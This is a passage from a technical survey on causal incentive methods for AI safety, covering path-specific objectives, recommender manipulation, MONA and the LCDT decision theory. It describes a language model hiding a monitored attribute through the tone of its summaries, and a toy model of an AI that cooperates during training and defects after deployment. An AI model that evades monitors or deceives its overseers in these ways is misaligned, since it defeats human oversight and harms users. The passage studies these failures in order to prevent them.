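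Counterfactual randomisation, a newer remedy described in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), changes the value that some of a variable's children receive while the others receive the original. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which counterfactual quantities experimenters can sample directly this way. Their follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), uses the example of an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. An auditor wants to know whether a car's colour affects the decision directly. Colour may also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car. Unlabelled obstacles on the road affect both the speed and the system's decision. Assigning cars to drivers at random can't separate these influences, but editing the colour in the footage can, because the system then sees one colour while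 the traffic responds to another.

The technique suits software because an auditor can edit its inputs one at a time. A user, however, forms an opinion and decides whether to click after reading the same post, and it is hard to see how a platform could give those two processes different posts.

### When one node feeds both kinds of path

Some effects cannot be measured even without hidden factors. Suppose a post influences the user only by holding their attention, A, which leads to clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers permit D → A → C → U and exclude D → A → O → C → U. To compute the permitted effect, they need the click to respond to the attention the user pays to the polarising post while the opinion responds to the attention the same user would have paid to the neutral one, but no experiment shows both for one person.

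Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a node like A a recanting witness, because it would have to behave as if the action had one value along one path and another value along the other. A node R, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if:

- a permitted path leads from the action to R;
- a permitted path leads from R to the outcome;
- an excluded path also leads from R to the outcome.

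If there is such a node, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that even perfect results from every ordinary experiment on the graph's variables would leave more than one possible value for it. If there is none and the exogenous variables are independent, the experiments determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues reverse the condition when they restate the theorem, saying that an effect is unidentifiable when there is no such node. But they explain why their own effects are unidentifiable by giving an example of such a node, so their argument relies on the original version.

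The proof compares two models that no experiment can tell apart. In terms of attention, there are three equally common kinds of user:

| Kind of user | First model: pays attention to | Second model: pays attention to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The polarising post only | Both posts |
| 2 | The neutral post only | The neutral post only |
| 3 | The neutral post only | Neither post |

In both models, the neutral post holds the attention of two thirds of users and the polarising post one third. Attentive users become polarised. Users who are attentive or polarised always click, and the rest click half the time. Setting the post, the attention or the opinion therefore gives the same results in either model. With the neutral post, 5/6 of users click. If attention responds to the polarising post while opinions stay as they would be under the neutral post, everybody clicks in the first model, an effect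 of +1/6, while the click rate stays at 5/6 in the second, an effect of zero.

The effects in the earlier table avoid this problem because the three paths separate at the decision and never divide again. Avin and colleagues use the HIV drug AZT to show how small the difference can be between an effect that experiments can identify and one they can't. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Experiments can identify the drug's effect on survival without the part that runs through painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. They can't identify the effect without the part that runs through antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and is therefore a recanting witness.

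Avin and colleagues also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. The designers in the attention example could therefore get an identifiable effect by excluding every path through attention, but this would also exclude the clicks they wanted to permit. Two recent papers similarly measure only the influence that reaches a mediator without passing through the node that prevents identification. Where measurements are missing, they use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about hidden ones. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four such strategies for cases with unmeasured common causes, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) covers cases where the node itself is hidden.

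### Assumptions, simulators and bounds

Designers who can't change the question have to bring in information from elsewhere, or accept a range. The attention example gives a different answer for each option:

| Basis for the estimate | Effect of the permitted path on the click rate |
|---|---|
| Experiments alone | Between 0 and +1/6 |
| Attention to one post is independent of attention to the other | +1/18 |
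| Everyone who would attend to the polarising post would also attend to the neutral one | 0 |
| A random stranger's attention replaces the user's own in forming the opinion | −1/18 |

Both assumptions in the middle rows concern the same user under two posts, so no ordinary experiment can test them fully. A simulator avoids this problem because its programmers wrote the functions and can replay the same random draws under both actions. Farquhar and colleagues compute their effects this way. The computed effects are exact for the simulated users, but even a simulator that matched every experiment on real users could be either of the two models above.

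The last row is a "recanting twin" effect, which Iván Díaz introduced in 2023. Experiments can identify it because it never requires knowing one person's attention under both posts. It is also zero whenever the path carries no effect for anyone. But it measures a different quantity from the original effect, and in this example its value is outside the range the original effect could take. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of effect in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. The signs disagreed in 5% to 43% of cases, and the ranking of paths by importance disagreed in 15% to 56%. Le and colleagues chose non-linear settings in which a path helps some individuals and harms others, so these rates are not typical of all applications. The two kinds of effect are equal in linear outcome models where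 the witness and the mediator don't interact. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper also derives limits on the gap between them, which an analyst can calculate from data before relying on the recanting-twin effect.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if experimenters can't sample a counterfactual quantity directly, even with unlimited counterfactual randomisation, data from feasible experiments can't determine it exactly without further assumptions about the functions. Such data can still narrow the range of possible values. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats the choice of experiments as an optimisation problem and labels each candidate as either a feasible trial or an assumption, so a designer can see how much of the narrowing comes from evidence.

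### Effects through another agent over time

Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid once an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose a user's click on Monday makes them more likely to return on Tuesday, which the designers permit, and also shifts their opinion, which the designers exclude. The click is then a recanting witness for the effect of Monday's post. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) calls the corresponding requirement "edge consistency", meaning that every later use of an intermediate variable must assume the same version of the actions that led to it.

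Other agents' later decisions also make the effect harder to measure. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis while a clinician decides whether to override it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient because the treatment was better, or because it would have made the clinician step in. For a single decision, a path-specific effect separates these two explanations by showing the clinician the alternative suggestion while the patient's outcome otherwise depends on the original one.

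This method no longer works over several rounds. Suppose the clinician ignores the suggestions but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. Blocking the suggestion's influence on the patient makes the effect through the clinician zero, even though a different treatment could have changed when the clinician took over. Leaving that influence in place can give a positive effect even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

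Triantafyllou and colleagues' agent-specific effect uses three versions of events. The first has the alternative suggestion and the second has the original. The third keeps the original suggestion and the AI system's original later actions, but the clinician later acts as they would have in the first version. The effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. An ordinary path-specific effect can't express this difference because it compares only two versions.

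The agent-specific effect is unidentifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. It becomes identifiable under noise monotonicity, which assumes that each variable's values have a known order and that a higher noise draw never moves the variable down that order. In the attention example, this assumption selects the second model, in which the effect is zero. In a test where the true model was known, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

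Triantafyllou and colleagues also simulated the sepsis case and examined treatments that would probably have turned a failure into a success. When the simulated clinician's trust in the AI system was set at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI system's alternative suggestions with a total effect above 0.8 also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. Much of the apparent benefit of a better suggestion therefore came from what the clinician did next. The simulated clinician was a trained policy, so these figures don't show how often real clinicians would respond this way.

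## Training an agent on permitted paths only

Designers who can compute a path-specific effect can also train an agent to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues call this target a path-specific objective (PSO). It scores each action by its effect on the agent's reward along the permitted paths, relative to a baseline action. If the designers exclude the opinion path and use the neutral post as the baseline, the polarising post's score falls from 0.78 under the ordinary objective to 0.36, while the neutral post's score stays at 0.44. The recommender now chooses the neutral post, although the designers haven't specified which opinions users should hold.

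### Delicate state and stability

The designers must first decide which parts of the environment the agent should not use as a means to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues call a part delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm).

A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no acceptable ranking, as with political opinions, or they may have one that the designers don't trust themselves to write down. A reward can be impossible to enforce. If the state is the computer that calculates the agent's reward, an agent that tampers with it can remove the penalty for tampering. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading system could profit by moving a share price. The designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as we expect judges to apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

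Because a PSO doesn't prevent side effects, it is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. A website that makes people type a confirmation before they delete their work protects the work well against accidents, but not against an intruder who wants to delete it. The stored work is stable and manipulable, so a PSO suits it.

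They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, because people can think critically and already face pressure from many directions. The method doesn't test this hypothesis. One harmful side effect is enough to show that a state is unstable, but it is much harder to show that no ordinary behaviour would harm the state.

In an earlier variant of the running example, moderate and polarised users click on the polarising post equally often. Opinion is unstable in this variant, but the post scores 0.78 under every baseline, so an agent trained with a PSO still shows it every time.

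### The objective over several steps

Farquhar and colleagues define the objective for a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They split the state at each time step t into a robust part, S_t, which the designers are content for the agent to influence, and a delicate part, Z_t. For a recommender that people use every day, S_t could be how often users visit and Z_t could be their opinions. The action A_t can affect both parts at the next step, the two parts can affect each other, and the reward can depend on either.

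The permitted graph, G′, leaves out the arrows from each action and each robust state to the next delicate state, from the current step onwards. Removing only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect route through the robust state. For example, a post could persuade users to visit more often, and the extra visits could change their opinions. All arrows out of the delicate state remain, so opinions still affect clicks and visits. The agent still observes the current delicate state before it acts.

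An action's score depends on what the agent will do later. The calculation therefore fills in all later decisions with the policy π that the agent currently expects to follow, which leaves a single open decision. For a candidate action a, a baseline action ā and one draw ε of the exogenous variables, the objective is

SE_G′(a, ā; U, ε)

where U is total reward and SE_G′ is the path-specific effect along G′. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, this equals

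U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after ā. The constant is the baseline action's utility. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their order. In the running example, the two posts have effects of 0 and −0.08, and adding the constant 0.44 gives the scores of 0.44 and 0.36.

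The proof that the agent has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the delicate state has three steps:

1. In G′, no directed path leads from the current action to any later delicate state, because the only arrows still entering a delicate state come from earlier delicate states. By the path test, G′ admits no ICI on any of them.
2. By Pearl's definition, the path-specific effect in the original model equals the total effect in a modified model, whose functions receive Z_ā in place of the real delicate state.
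3. An agent that is optimal for the PSO is therefore an ordinary optimal agent in the modified model. Its incentives are those of the model in which it is optimal, and the graph of that model is G′.

The third step limits what the result means, because in the real environment opinion still lies on a path to clicks and an ordinary optimiser would still have an ICI on it. The PSO-trained recommender lacks this incentive only because it is not optimal there, getting 0.44 when it could get 0.78. The guarantee depends on training that actually optimises the modified objective.

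For the reasons in the previous section, experiments on real users can't determine these effects beyond a single time step, so designers have to compute them in a simulator or approximate them.

### Choosing the baseline

The formula does not specify where the baseline values Z_ā come from. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set them. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would evolve if the agent followed a trusted policy, one the designers consider harmless, but this requires a good simulator of the whole system. Designers without one can write a rule for how the state tends to change from one step to the next, such as how opinions shift. The simplest option is to freeze the state at a recorded value, which is reasonable if it would not have changed much anyway. Designers also need some way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when it consists of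 beliefs.

Whatever its source, the baseline must not depend on the current action or on anything the action affects. Otherwise, this dependence restores the path from the action through the delicate state to the reward, and with it the ICI. In the extreme case, the designers set each user's opinion to the one the chosen post actually produces, and the scores are then 0.44 and 0.78, the same as under the ordinary objective. The baseline should also not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that learning algorithms converge would no longer apply.

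A baseline can meet these conditions and still give a bad result. Let b be the chance that a user is polarised under the baseline. The neutral post scores 0.45 − 0.1b and the polarising post scores 0.3 + 0.6b. The two are equal when b is about 0.21, and above that the polarising post wins. The table applies this to several baselines, with invented figures for the frozen state and the rule:

| Baseline | Polarised users under the baseline | Neutral post | Polarising post | Agent shows |
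|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy: always the neutral post | 10% | 0.44 | 0.36 | Neutral |
| Frozen state: 20% of users polarised | 20% | 0.43 | 0.42 | Neutral |
| State rule: that share rises by 5 points | 25% | 0.425 | 0.45 | Polarising |
| Trusted policy: a post at random | 45% | 0.405 | 0.57 | Polarising |

None of these baselines depends on the current action, so the agent has no ICI on opinion in any row. Yet in the last two rows it shows the polarising post every time and polarises 80% of users, as an ordinary optimiser would. It does this because it plans for an audience that is already partly polarised, and the polarising post is the best choice for that audience.

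In this example, a random policy polarises 45% of users. Even a baseline policy that shows the polarising post only 17% of the time pushes b past the threshold. A platform that used last month's recommender as its trusted policy could therefore go wrong if that recommender had been trying out the polarising post on one user in five. Freezing the state has a similar weakness. If the platform records opinions only after an ordinary recommender has polarised 80% of its users, the scores are 0.37 and 0.78, and the new recommender continues the polarisation.

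The graph determines whether the agent has an incentive to change opinions, and the theorem concerns only this. The baseline determines which opinions the agent caters to.

### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a very small environment, where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, and completing either ends the episode. A person is standing on the short path, and while they are there, nothing happens if the agent tries to take it. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

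The researchers froze that position as the baseline. While the person is on the path, the agent plans as if they will stay there whatever it does. The short way then never pays, and the best available return is 1. They compared the agents' ordinary returns with an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, a penalty that the agents never saw:

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Oracle return |
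|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| PSO | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| PSO, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, a random action sometimes pushes the person into the river. The next decision starts from this new position, so the agent plans as if the person will stay in the river and takes the short way. Each accident raises the episode's return from 1 to 10, so an average of 1.43 corresponds to about one accident in twenty episodes. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would have an oracle return of about 0.5, because it would incur the same penalties without the higher return from the short way.

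This flexibility depends on freezing the position again at each decision. If the designers had fixed it permanently at its starting value, the agent would have kept taking the long way round even when the path was empty. In the running example, an agent that knew each user's type and used the neutral post as its baseline would have the same flexibility. It would show the polarising post to the 10% of users who become polarised whatever they see, and the neutral post to everyone else. This would raise its real utility from 0.44 to 0.495 without changing anyone's opinion.

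The example also shows that the objective does little to protect the person. With the payoffs above, barging and then going the long way also adds up to 1 in the planning model, so the agent leaves the person alone only if it slightly prefers to finish sooner. The clumsy agent also has a higher ordinary return than the careful one, so a developer who trained several agents with a PSO and kept the one that earned the most ordinary reward would favor agents that cause accidents.

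### Hidden incentives and context swapping

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this kind of selection in systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. For example, a recommender trained to predict clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. If training adjusts the system only to improve each prediction in turn, the incentive to make users more predictable still exists but stays hidden, because the system never learns to use that method.

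An outer layer of training can favor learners that influence their own environment, even if nobody changes the reward. For example, population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to have made its own environment easier gets a better score, so the process copies it.

One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. A learner trained to maximise only its current reward should therefore never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. With population-based training and large populations, many learned to cooperate. The same pattern appeared in a prediction task, where some learners made a bad guess when it would make a later target easier to predict.

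Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward at one step, it has left that copy by the time the benefit arrives, and a rival collects it. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of simple learners. The exceptions were small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. However, swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender.

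In that simulation, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer a recommender with no incentive to alter users' preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

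### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues reused this simulation to test their method. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a small neural network picks an article type for each user who arrives, and more loyal types of user arrive more often. The network gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in whatever they were shown. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may win return visits through good service but should not try to change people's tastes.

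The PSO replaced the score that decides which networks get copied. Instead of counting clicks from users as they had become, the new score used the clicks that the network would have received from users with baseline preferences. The researchers tried all three kinds of baseline:

- the preferences that users had at the start (frozen state);
- the preferences that users would have developed under uniformly random recommendations (trusted policy);
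- preferences in which each user type's favourite topic became slightly more favoured at every step (state rule).

Across 100 random seeds, all three reduced preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary population-based training. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. It probably did no harm here because random articles spread users' attention over ten topics, whereas in the running example half of the random posts push users in the same direction. Accuracy hardly changed, and loyalty changed as much as before, as the researchers intended. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time.

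Context swapping led to less drift at first but more by the end of training. Moving the networks between environments slowed their learning, which delayed the drift. It also kept them from fitting any one environment too closely, so they eventually became more accurate, and accurate recommenders change users more. Farquhar and colleagues identify two differences between context swapping and a true policy baseline. Each network returns to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The environments also diverge over time, while a policy baseline starts again from the present state at each decision.

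Preferences drifted under every method, including a recommender that chose articles at random. The simulation guarantees this because its users always become more interested in what they see. A good recommender increases the drift by repeatedly showing users the topics they already like. Some of the drift under ordinary training came from selecting networks that benefited from it, and the PSO removed that part. The rest came from recommending well, and no change to the incentives could remove it without making the recommendations worse.

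Preferences in this environment are therefore unstable, and a PSO can't make them safe. The simulation can't show how unstable real preferences are, because Krueger and colleagues chose the rule that causes the drift. They based the rule on psychological experiments in which people who had seen a false news story later rated it as more accurate, so the rule has some support. The results also measure only how far preferences moved, not whether users were worse off. Farquhar and colleagues could not calculate an oracle return here, as they had in the barging example, because they did not know which preferences would be good.

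### Later tests and objections

The most thorough later analysis is by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change. One objective, which they identify with that of Farquhar and colleagues, evaluates each action by the preferences the user would have had if the system had done nothing. They judged the best policy under this objective acceptable in two of five toy cases, undesirable in two and hard to assess in one. They stress that these verdicts are their own value judgements.

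One of the acceptable cases involves Bob, whom the system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate the first step but enjoy the content afterwards. An ordinary agent that maximises his satisfaction over more than two steps converts him, but one that uses his natural preferences doesn't, because he wouldn't otherwise have wanted such content.

The two failures have the opposite structure. Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. He would go on dreaming if left alone, so an agent that evaluates his life by his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. In the other case, clickbait attracts users in the short run but makes them lose trust in the recommendations. An agent that plans as if users keep their original trust serves clickbait forever. An ordinary agent that maximised the user's satisfaction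 at each moment would behave better in both cases, because it would take the user's later unhappiness into account. It would leave Derek alone and serve proper news until the final step.

Excluding a path removes every incentive that runs through it, including any that would have discouraged the agent from doing harm. The agent could profit from changing the delicate state in both the barging and polarisation examples, so these examples don't reveal this problem. Before excluding a path, designers should check whether users' reactions along it reward the agent for manipulation, punish it for bad service, or both, as will often be the case.

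Carroll and colleagues also object to relying on stability, citing the drift in the recommender simulation as one reason. Their definition of an incentive for influence includes side effects and resembles the impact incentive described earlier, with a system that does nothing as the baseline. They then consider an agent that may maximise satisfaction only in ways that leave the development of preferences unchanged. This agent doesn't need the state to be stable, but in most of their examples its only permitted policy is to do nothing.

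Another objection is that people welcome some changes to their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to a recommender changing their preferences, so systems should learn people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may ask a music service to help them learn to enjoy opera. If the service's designers exclude every effect that works through the user's taste, training will not reward the service for succeeding. The betting game of Sahbane and colleagues is an extreme case, because a PSO left the signaller with nothing to learn.

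In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a related method on language models. They train an agent so that each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent then has an ICI on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. The method needs no list of delicate variables because it cuts paths according to when they reach the reward, rather than what they pass through, as a PSO does. It can't prevent manipulation within a single step, such as a flattering answer that wins immediate approval.

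In one experiment, a language model summarises a loan application and then decides whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality affects how the loan performs, but a monitor penalises any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its summary and use it in the decision, but the new method did not.

The researchers then let a frozen model make the decision from the summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval in place of the overseer's judgement. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. Approval now depended on the effects of the action, which reopened the path that the method had cut. A PSO fails in the same way if its baseline depends on the current action, and the experiment shows that a trained model can find such a route even through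 something as slight as tone.

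## Ignoring every path that runs through another agent's decision

A path-specific objective works only if designers can list the delicate parts of the environment and supply baseline values for them. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposed a blunter decision rule that excludes every path through another agent's decision. They wanted to prevent deception, but doubted that anyone could define it well enough to forbid it, since a capable system would exploit any gap in the definition. So they looked for a broader restriction that rules out deception along with some harmless behaviour. An agent that plans as if it can't change anyone else's decisions gains nothing by deceiving them.

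LCDT, or "lonely causal decision theory", modifies causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. The ordinary optimiser in the running example follows CDT. In Shimi and Hubinger's diagrams, a utility node represents what the agent pursues, which may differ from what training rewards. LCDT therefore describes a kind of agent that training might produce, but doesn't explain how to produce one.

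### How the rule works

An LCDT agent needs an accurate causal diagram with labels on the decision nodes. It then takes four steps:

1. Find every decision downstream of the current one, including the agent's own later decisions.
2. Follow each path from the current decision to one of those nodes, and cut the last arrow on the path.
3. Give each of those nodes a distribution that doesn't depend on the current action. The agent has a prior, which is a fixed estimate of how likely it is to take each action, and it averages the other agent's response over that prior.
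4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram, and carry it out in the real world.

In the running example, suppose the click is the user's decision. Two paths lead from the post to the click, D → C and D → O → C, so LCDT cuts D → C and O → C. If the prior gives each post a probability of one half, the click rate becomes (0.49 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.635, whichever post the recommender shows. The neutral post scores 0.635 − 0.05 = 0.585 and the polarising post scores 0.635. The difference of 0.05 is the fee, and it would be the same under any other prior.

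Only the fee counts towards the recommender's objective, as under the earlier rule against influencing the user at all. The recommender therefore shows the polarising post every time again, though it has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions or clicks.

If the designers don't label the click as a decision, LCDT cuts nothing, and the recommender is an ordinary optimiser that shows the polarising post for the clicks. The two versions behave alike until somebody changes the costs. If a regulator puts a charge of 0.10 on the polarising post, the LCDT recommender switches to the neutral one, because it compares only the charge with the fee. The ordinary optimiser keeps showing the polarising post, because 0.68 still beats 0.44. Small costs are enough to change what an LCDT agent does, even when nobody intended them to.

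### The planning model and the prior

Shimi and Hubinger described the rule in words, and Koen Holtman translated it into causal influence diagrams in a comment on the post. The agent's accurate model is a SCIM. Cutting the arrows turns it into a second SCIM, the planning model, whose predictions of how other agents will respond are deliberately wrong. The agent computes the best action in the planning model and takes it in reality, so Holtman counts LCDT as a form of counterfactual planning. The cuts remove the agent's ICI on every later decision. Holtman linked this to earlier work on making AI systems indifferent to whether people correct them.

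The translation also showed that the post hadn't specified where the accurate model comes from or who labels the decisions. Labelling is easy in a hand-built game, but a learned model may combine people and objects in a single node. Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that language models would pick up the concept of an agent from human writing. They also suggested teaching the system to imitate how people attribute intentions, because people tend to see agents where there are none, and it is safer to label too many nodes than too few.

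The other gap was the prior, which Shimi and Hubinger say makes no difference in their test problems. The prior can matter only if the agent can affect some later variable without going through another agent, and an agent further downstream also affects that variable. The recommender meets both conditions, because the fee and the click both feed into its utility. But the two are simply added together, so the prior cancels out.

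The prior no longer cancels out if the modeller labels the opinion as the user's decision and leaves the click as a chance node. LCDT then cuts only D → O, so the post still affects clicks directly. The prior has the same effect as the baseline policy in a path-specific objective, and the agent chooses the polarising post if its prior probability is above about 0.16. If the prior reflects the agent's past behaviour, the agent will therefore tend to repeat that behaviour.

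The prior also determines whether the agent makes long-term plans. LCDT stops an agent from trying to influence its own later decisions, but not from making the world more convenient for them. Suppose building a paperclip factory costs 1 today, and the factory earns 10 tomorrow if the agent then decides to run it. An LCDT agent builds the factory if its prior puts the chance of running it above 10%. Steven Byrnes suggested a prior under which the agent expects to do nothing ever again. This would prevent all such plans, but it would also stop the agent from gathering information or thinking a problem through in stages. A more realistic prior brings long-term planning back. Shimi accepted this as a fair concern for agents that solve problems directly, and didn't know how to decide where the prior should come from.

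Holtman tried to show that the prior matters with an example in which an agent shoots a football left or right at close range, and a human goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the shot. The agent is better at shooting left, so Holtman argued that a realistic prior would make the goalkeeper in the planning model expect a left shot, and the agent would gain by shooting right. Holtman considered this a form of deception that LCDT should have prevented. Shimi pointed out that no arrow runs from the shot to the goalkeeper's decision, so LCDT cuts nothing and does not use the prior. Holtman agreed, and said that the example needs a series of shots from which the goalkeeper can learn.

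As a hypothetical example, suppose a left shot scores 50% of the time if the goalkeeper goes left, a right shot scores 30% of the time if the goalkeeper goes right, and either shot scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper goes the other way. After many left shots, the goalkeeper goes left 80% of the time. A left shot now scores 58% of the time and a right shot 78%, so the LCDT agent shoots right. It ignores how this shot will change where the goalkeeper goes next. An ordinary planner would consider this, and in equilibrium it would shoot left 60% of the time.

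Holtman suggested a random prior as a safer choice. If the goalkeeper in the planning model is equally likely to go left or right, the agent shoots left, because left shots score 70% of the time and right shots 60%. But a goalkeeper who knew this could go left every time. Shimi also doubted that the original behaviour was deceptive, since the shot reveals what the agent wants.

### The test problems

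Shimi and Hubinger compared LCDT with CDT on a set of small decision problems. They worked out the answers on paper and trained no agents.

| Problem | Behaviour the designers want | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a human | Pick the human's likelier action | As wanted | As wanted |
| Imitate a human repeatedly | Match every early action | Fails early on purpose | As wanted |
| Win approval, computed by a program | Pick the approved action | As wanted | As wanted |
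| Win approval, given by a human | Pick the approved action | As wanted | Indifferent |
| Imitate a simulated expert, with an option to alter the simulation | Leave the simulation alone | Alters it | Indifferent |
| Pass through training, then deployment | Defect at once | Sometimes waits | As wanted |

The basic imitation problem tests whether a rule is too restrictive for the simplest tasks. A human takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for matching the human's action. The agent's decision doesn't affect the human, so LCDT cuts no links and the agent picks the more likely action.

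In the repeated version, the agent knows what the human will do in every round but the last. If the agent mismatches the human in all the earlier rounds, the human copies the agent's action in the last round. Otherwise the human picks at random. Suppose a match is worth 1 in each of three early rounds and 10 in the last. Honest imitation earns 3 + 5 = 8 on average, while failing on purpose earns 10, so a CDT agent fails the early rounds. An LCDT agent plans as if nothing it does can affect the human's last choice, so it matches the human in the early rounds.

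Several problems add an earlier decision at which the agent can choose the algorithm it will run later. When the agent is only imitating a human or seeking approval, CDT gives it no reason to change, because its later self will already make the best choice. CDT does give it a reason when it has to match its own simulation of HCH, an imaginary expert who answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A CDT agent would alter the simulation so that the expert gives the same answer every time, which is easy to match. LCDT cuts every arrow out of the self-modification decision, so the agent sees no benefit in altering anything. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever takes the least effort, which here means leaving itself unchanged. In the running example, the action that takes the least effort is the harmful one.

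Shimi and Hubinger also tried several variants of LCDT. One lets influence pass through a set number of decisions before cutting it. Even with a limit of one, the agent cheats in the repeated imitation problem and modifies itself in every problem that allows it except imitation. Another variant, symmetric CDT, also cuts the arrows between all the other agents, as if they followed LCDT too. It can't represent people consulting each other, so it can't predict HCH. Two "Nash" variants assume that other agents will do whatever leaves the agent worst off, with or without seeing what it did. Shimi and Hubinger judged this too paranoid to be useful, and in some problems the version based on LCDT leaves the agent indifferent.

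### Hiding until deployment

The training and deployment problem is a simple model of a deceptive AI system. The agent passes through training nodes, where an overseer checks its action, and then deployment nodes, which have no overseer. It can't tell the nodes apart. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the process, and defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent to the next node, and cooperating at every node earns nothing. The designers want the agent to defect immediately, because defecting in training reveals a bad incentive while they can still correct it.

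With one node of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d at each has an expected utility of

d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d²

This is largest when d = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. Shimi and Hubinger say that most analyses give 1/3, which would yield only 1.22 here. But 1/3 is the best probability of turning off in a classic puzzle with different payoffs, Arbital's *absentminded driver*. The driver comes to two identical junctions and, at each, can't remember whether it is the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

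A CDT agent's choice is harder to determine because the agent reconsiders at each node. Arbital describes two methods from 1997. Robert Aumann and colleagues assume that a choice at one node doesn't change the choice at the other, and their method also gives 5/8 for the deception problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines CDT for forgetful players using the same assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that a new policy would also apply at any later node but can't change the probability that the agent has already passed the first. Their method gives 3/4.

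Shimi and Hubinger thought a CDT agent might approach certain defection if deployment nodes vastly outnumbered training nodes. In fact, under the best advance plan, the agent becomes less likely to defect at each node as deployment nodes are added. With one training node and ten deployment nodes, it defects with probability 0.24 at each. It gets through training 76% of the time and has a 71% chance overall of defecting after deployment. The correct figures therefore support the worry behind the problem more strongly than their post did, since an agent with many later chances to defect can wait.

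An LCDT agent plans as if its actions can't affect the overseer, so both actions look equally good at a training node. Defecting is better at a deployment node. Since the agent can't tell which kind of node it has reached, it always defects, as long as it gives deployment some probability. If it were certain that it always defects, it would know it was still at the first training node and would be indifferent between the two actions.

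### What an LCDT agent can't do, and what it still can

The most obvious drawback, which Shimi and Hubinger concede, is that an LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it plans as if asking will make no difference. Holtman concluded that a reinforcement learning agent whose reward comes from a human will see every policy as equally good and stop responding to its reward. If a sensor supplies the reward instead, the agent may work well and will have less incentive to trick bystanders into helping, but it will also predict their reactions badly.

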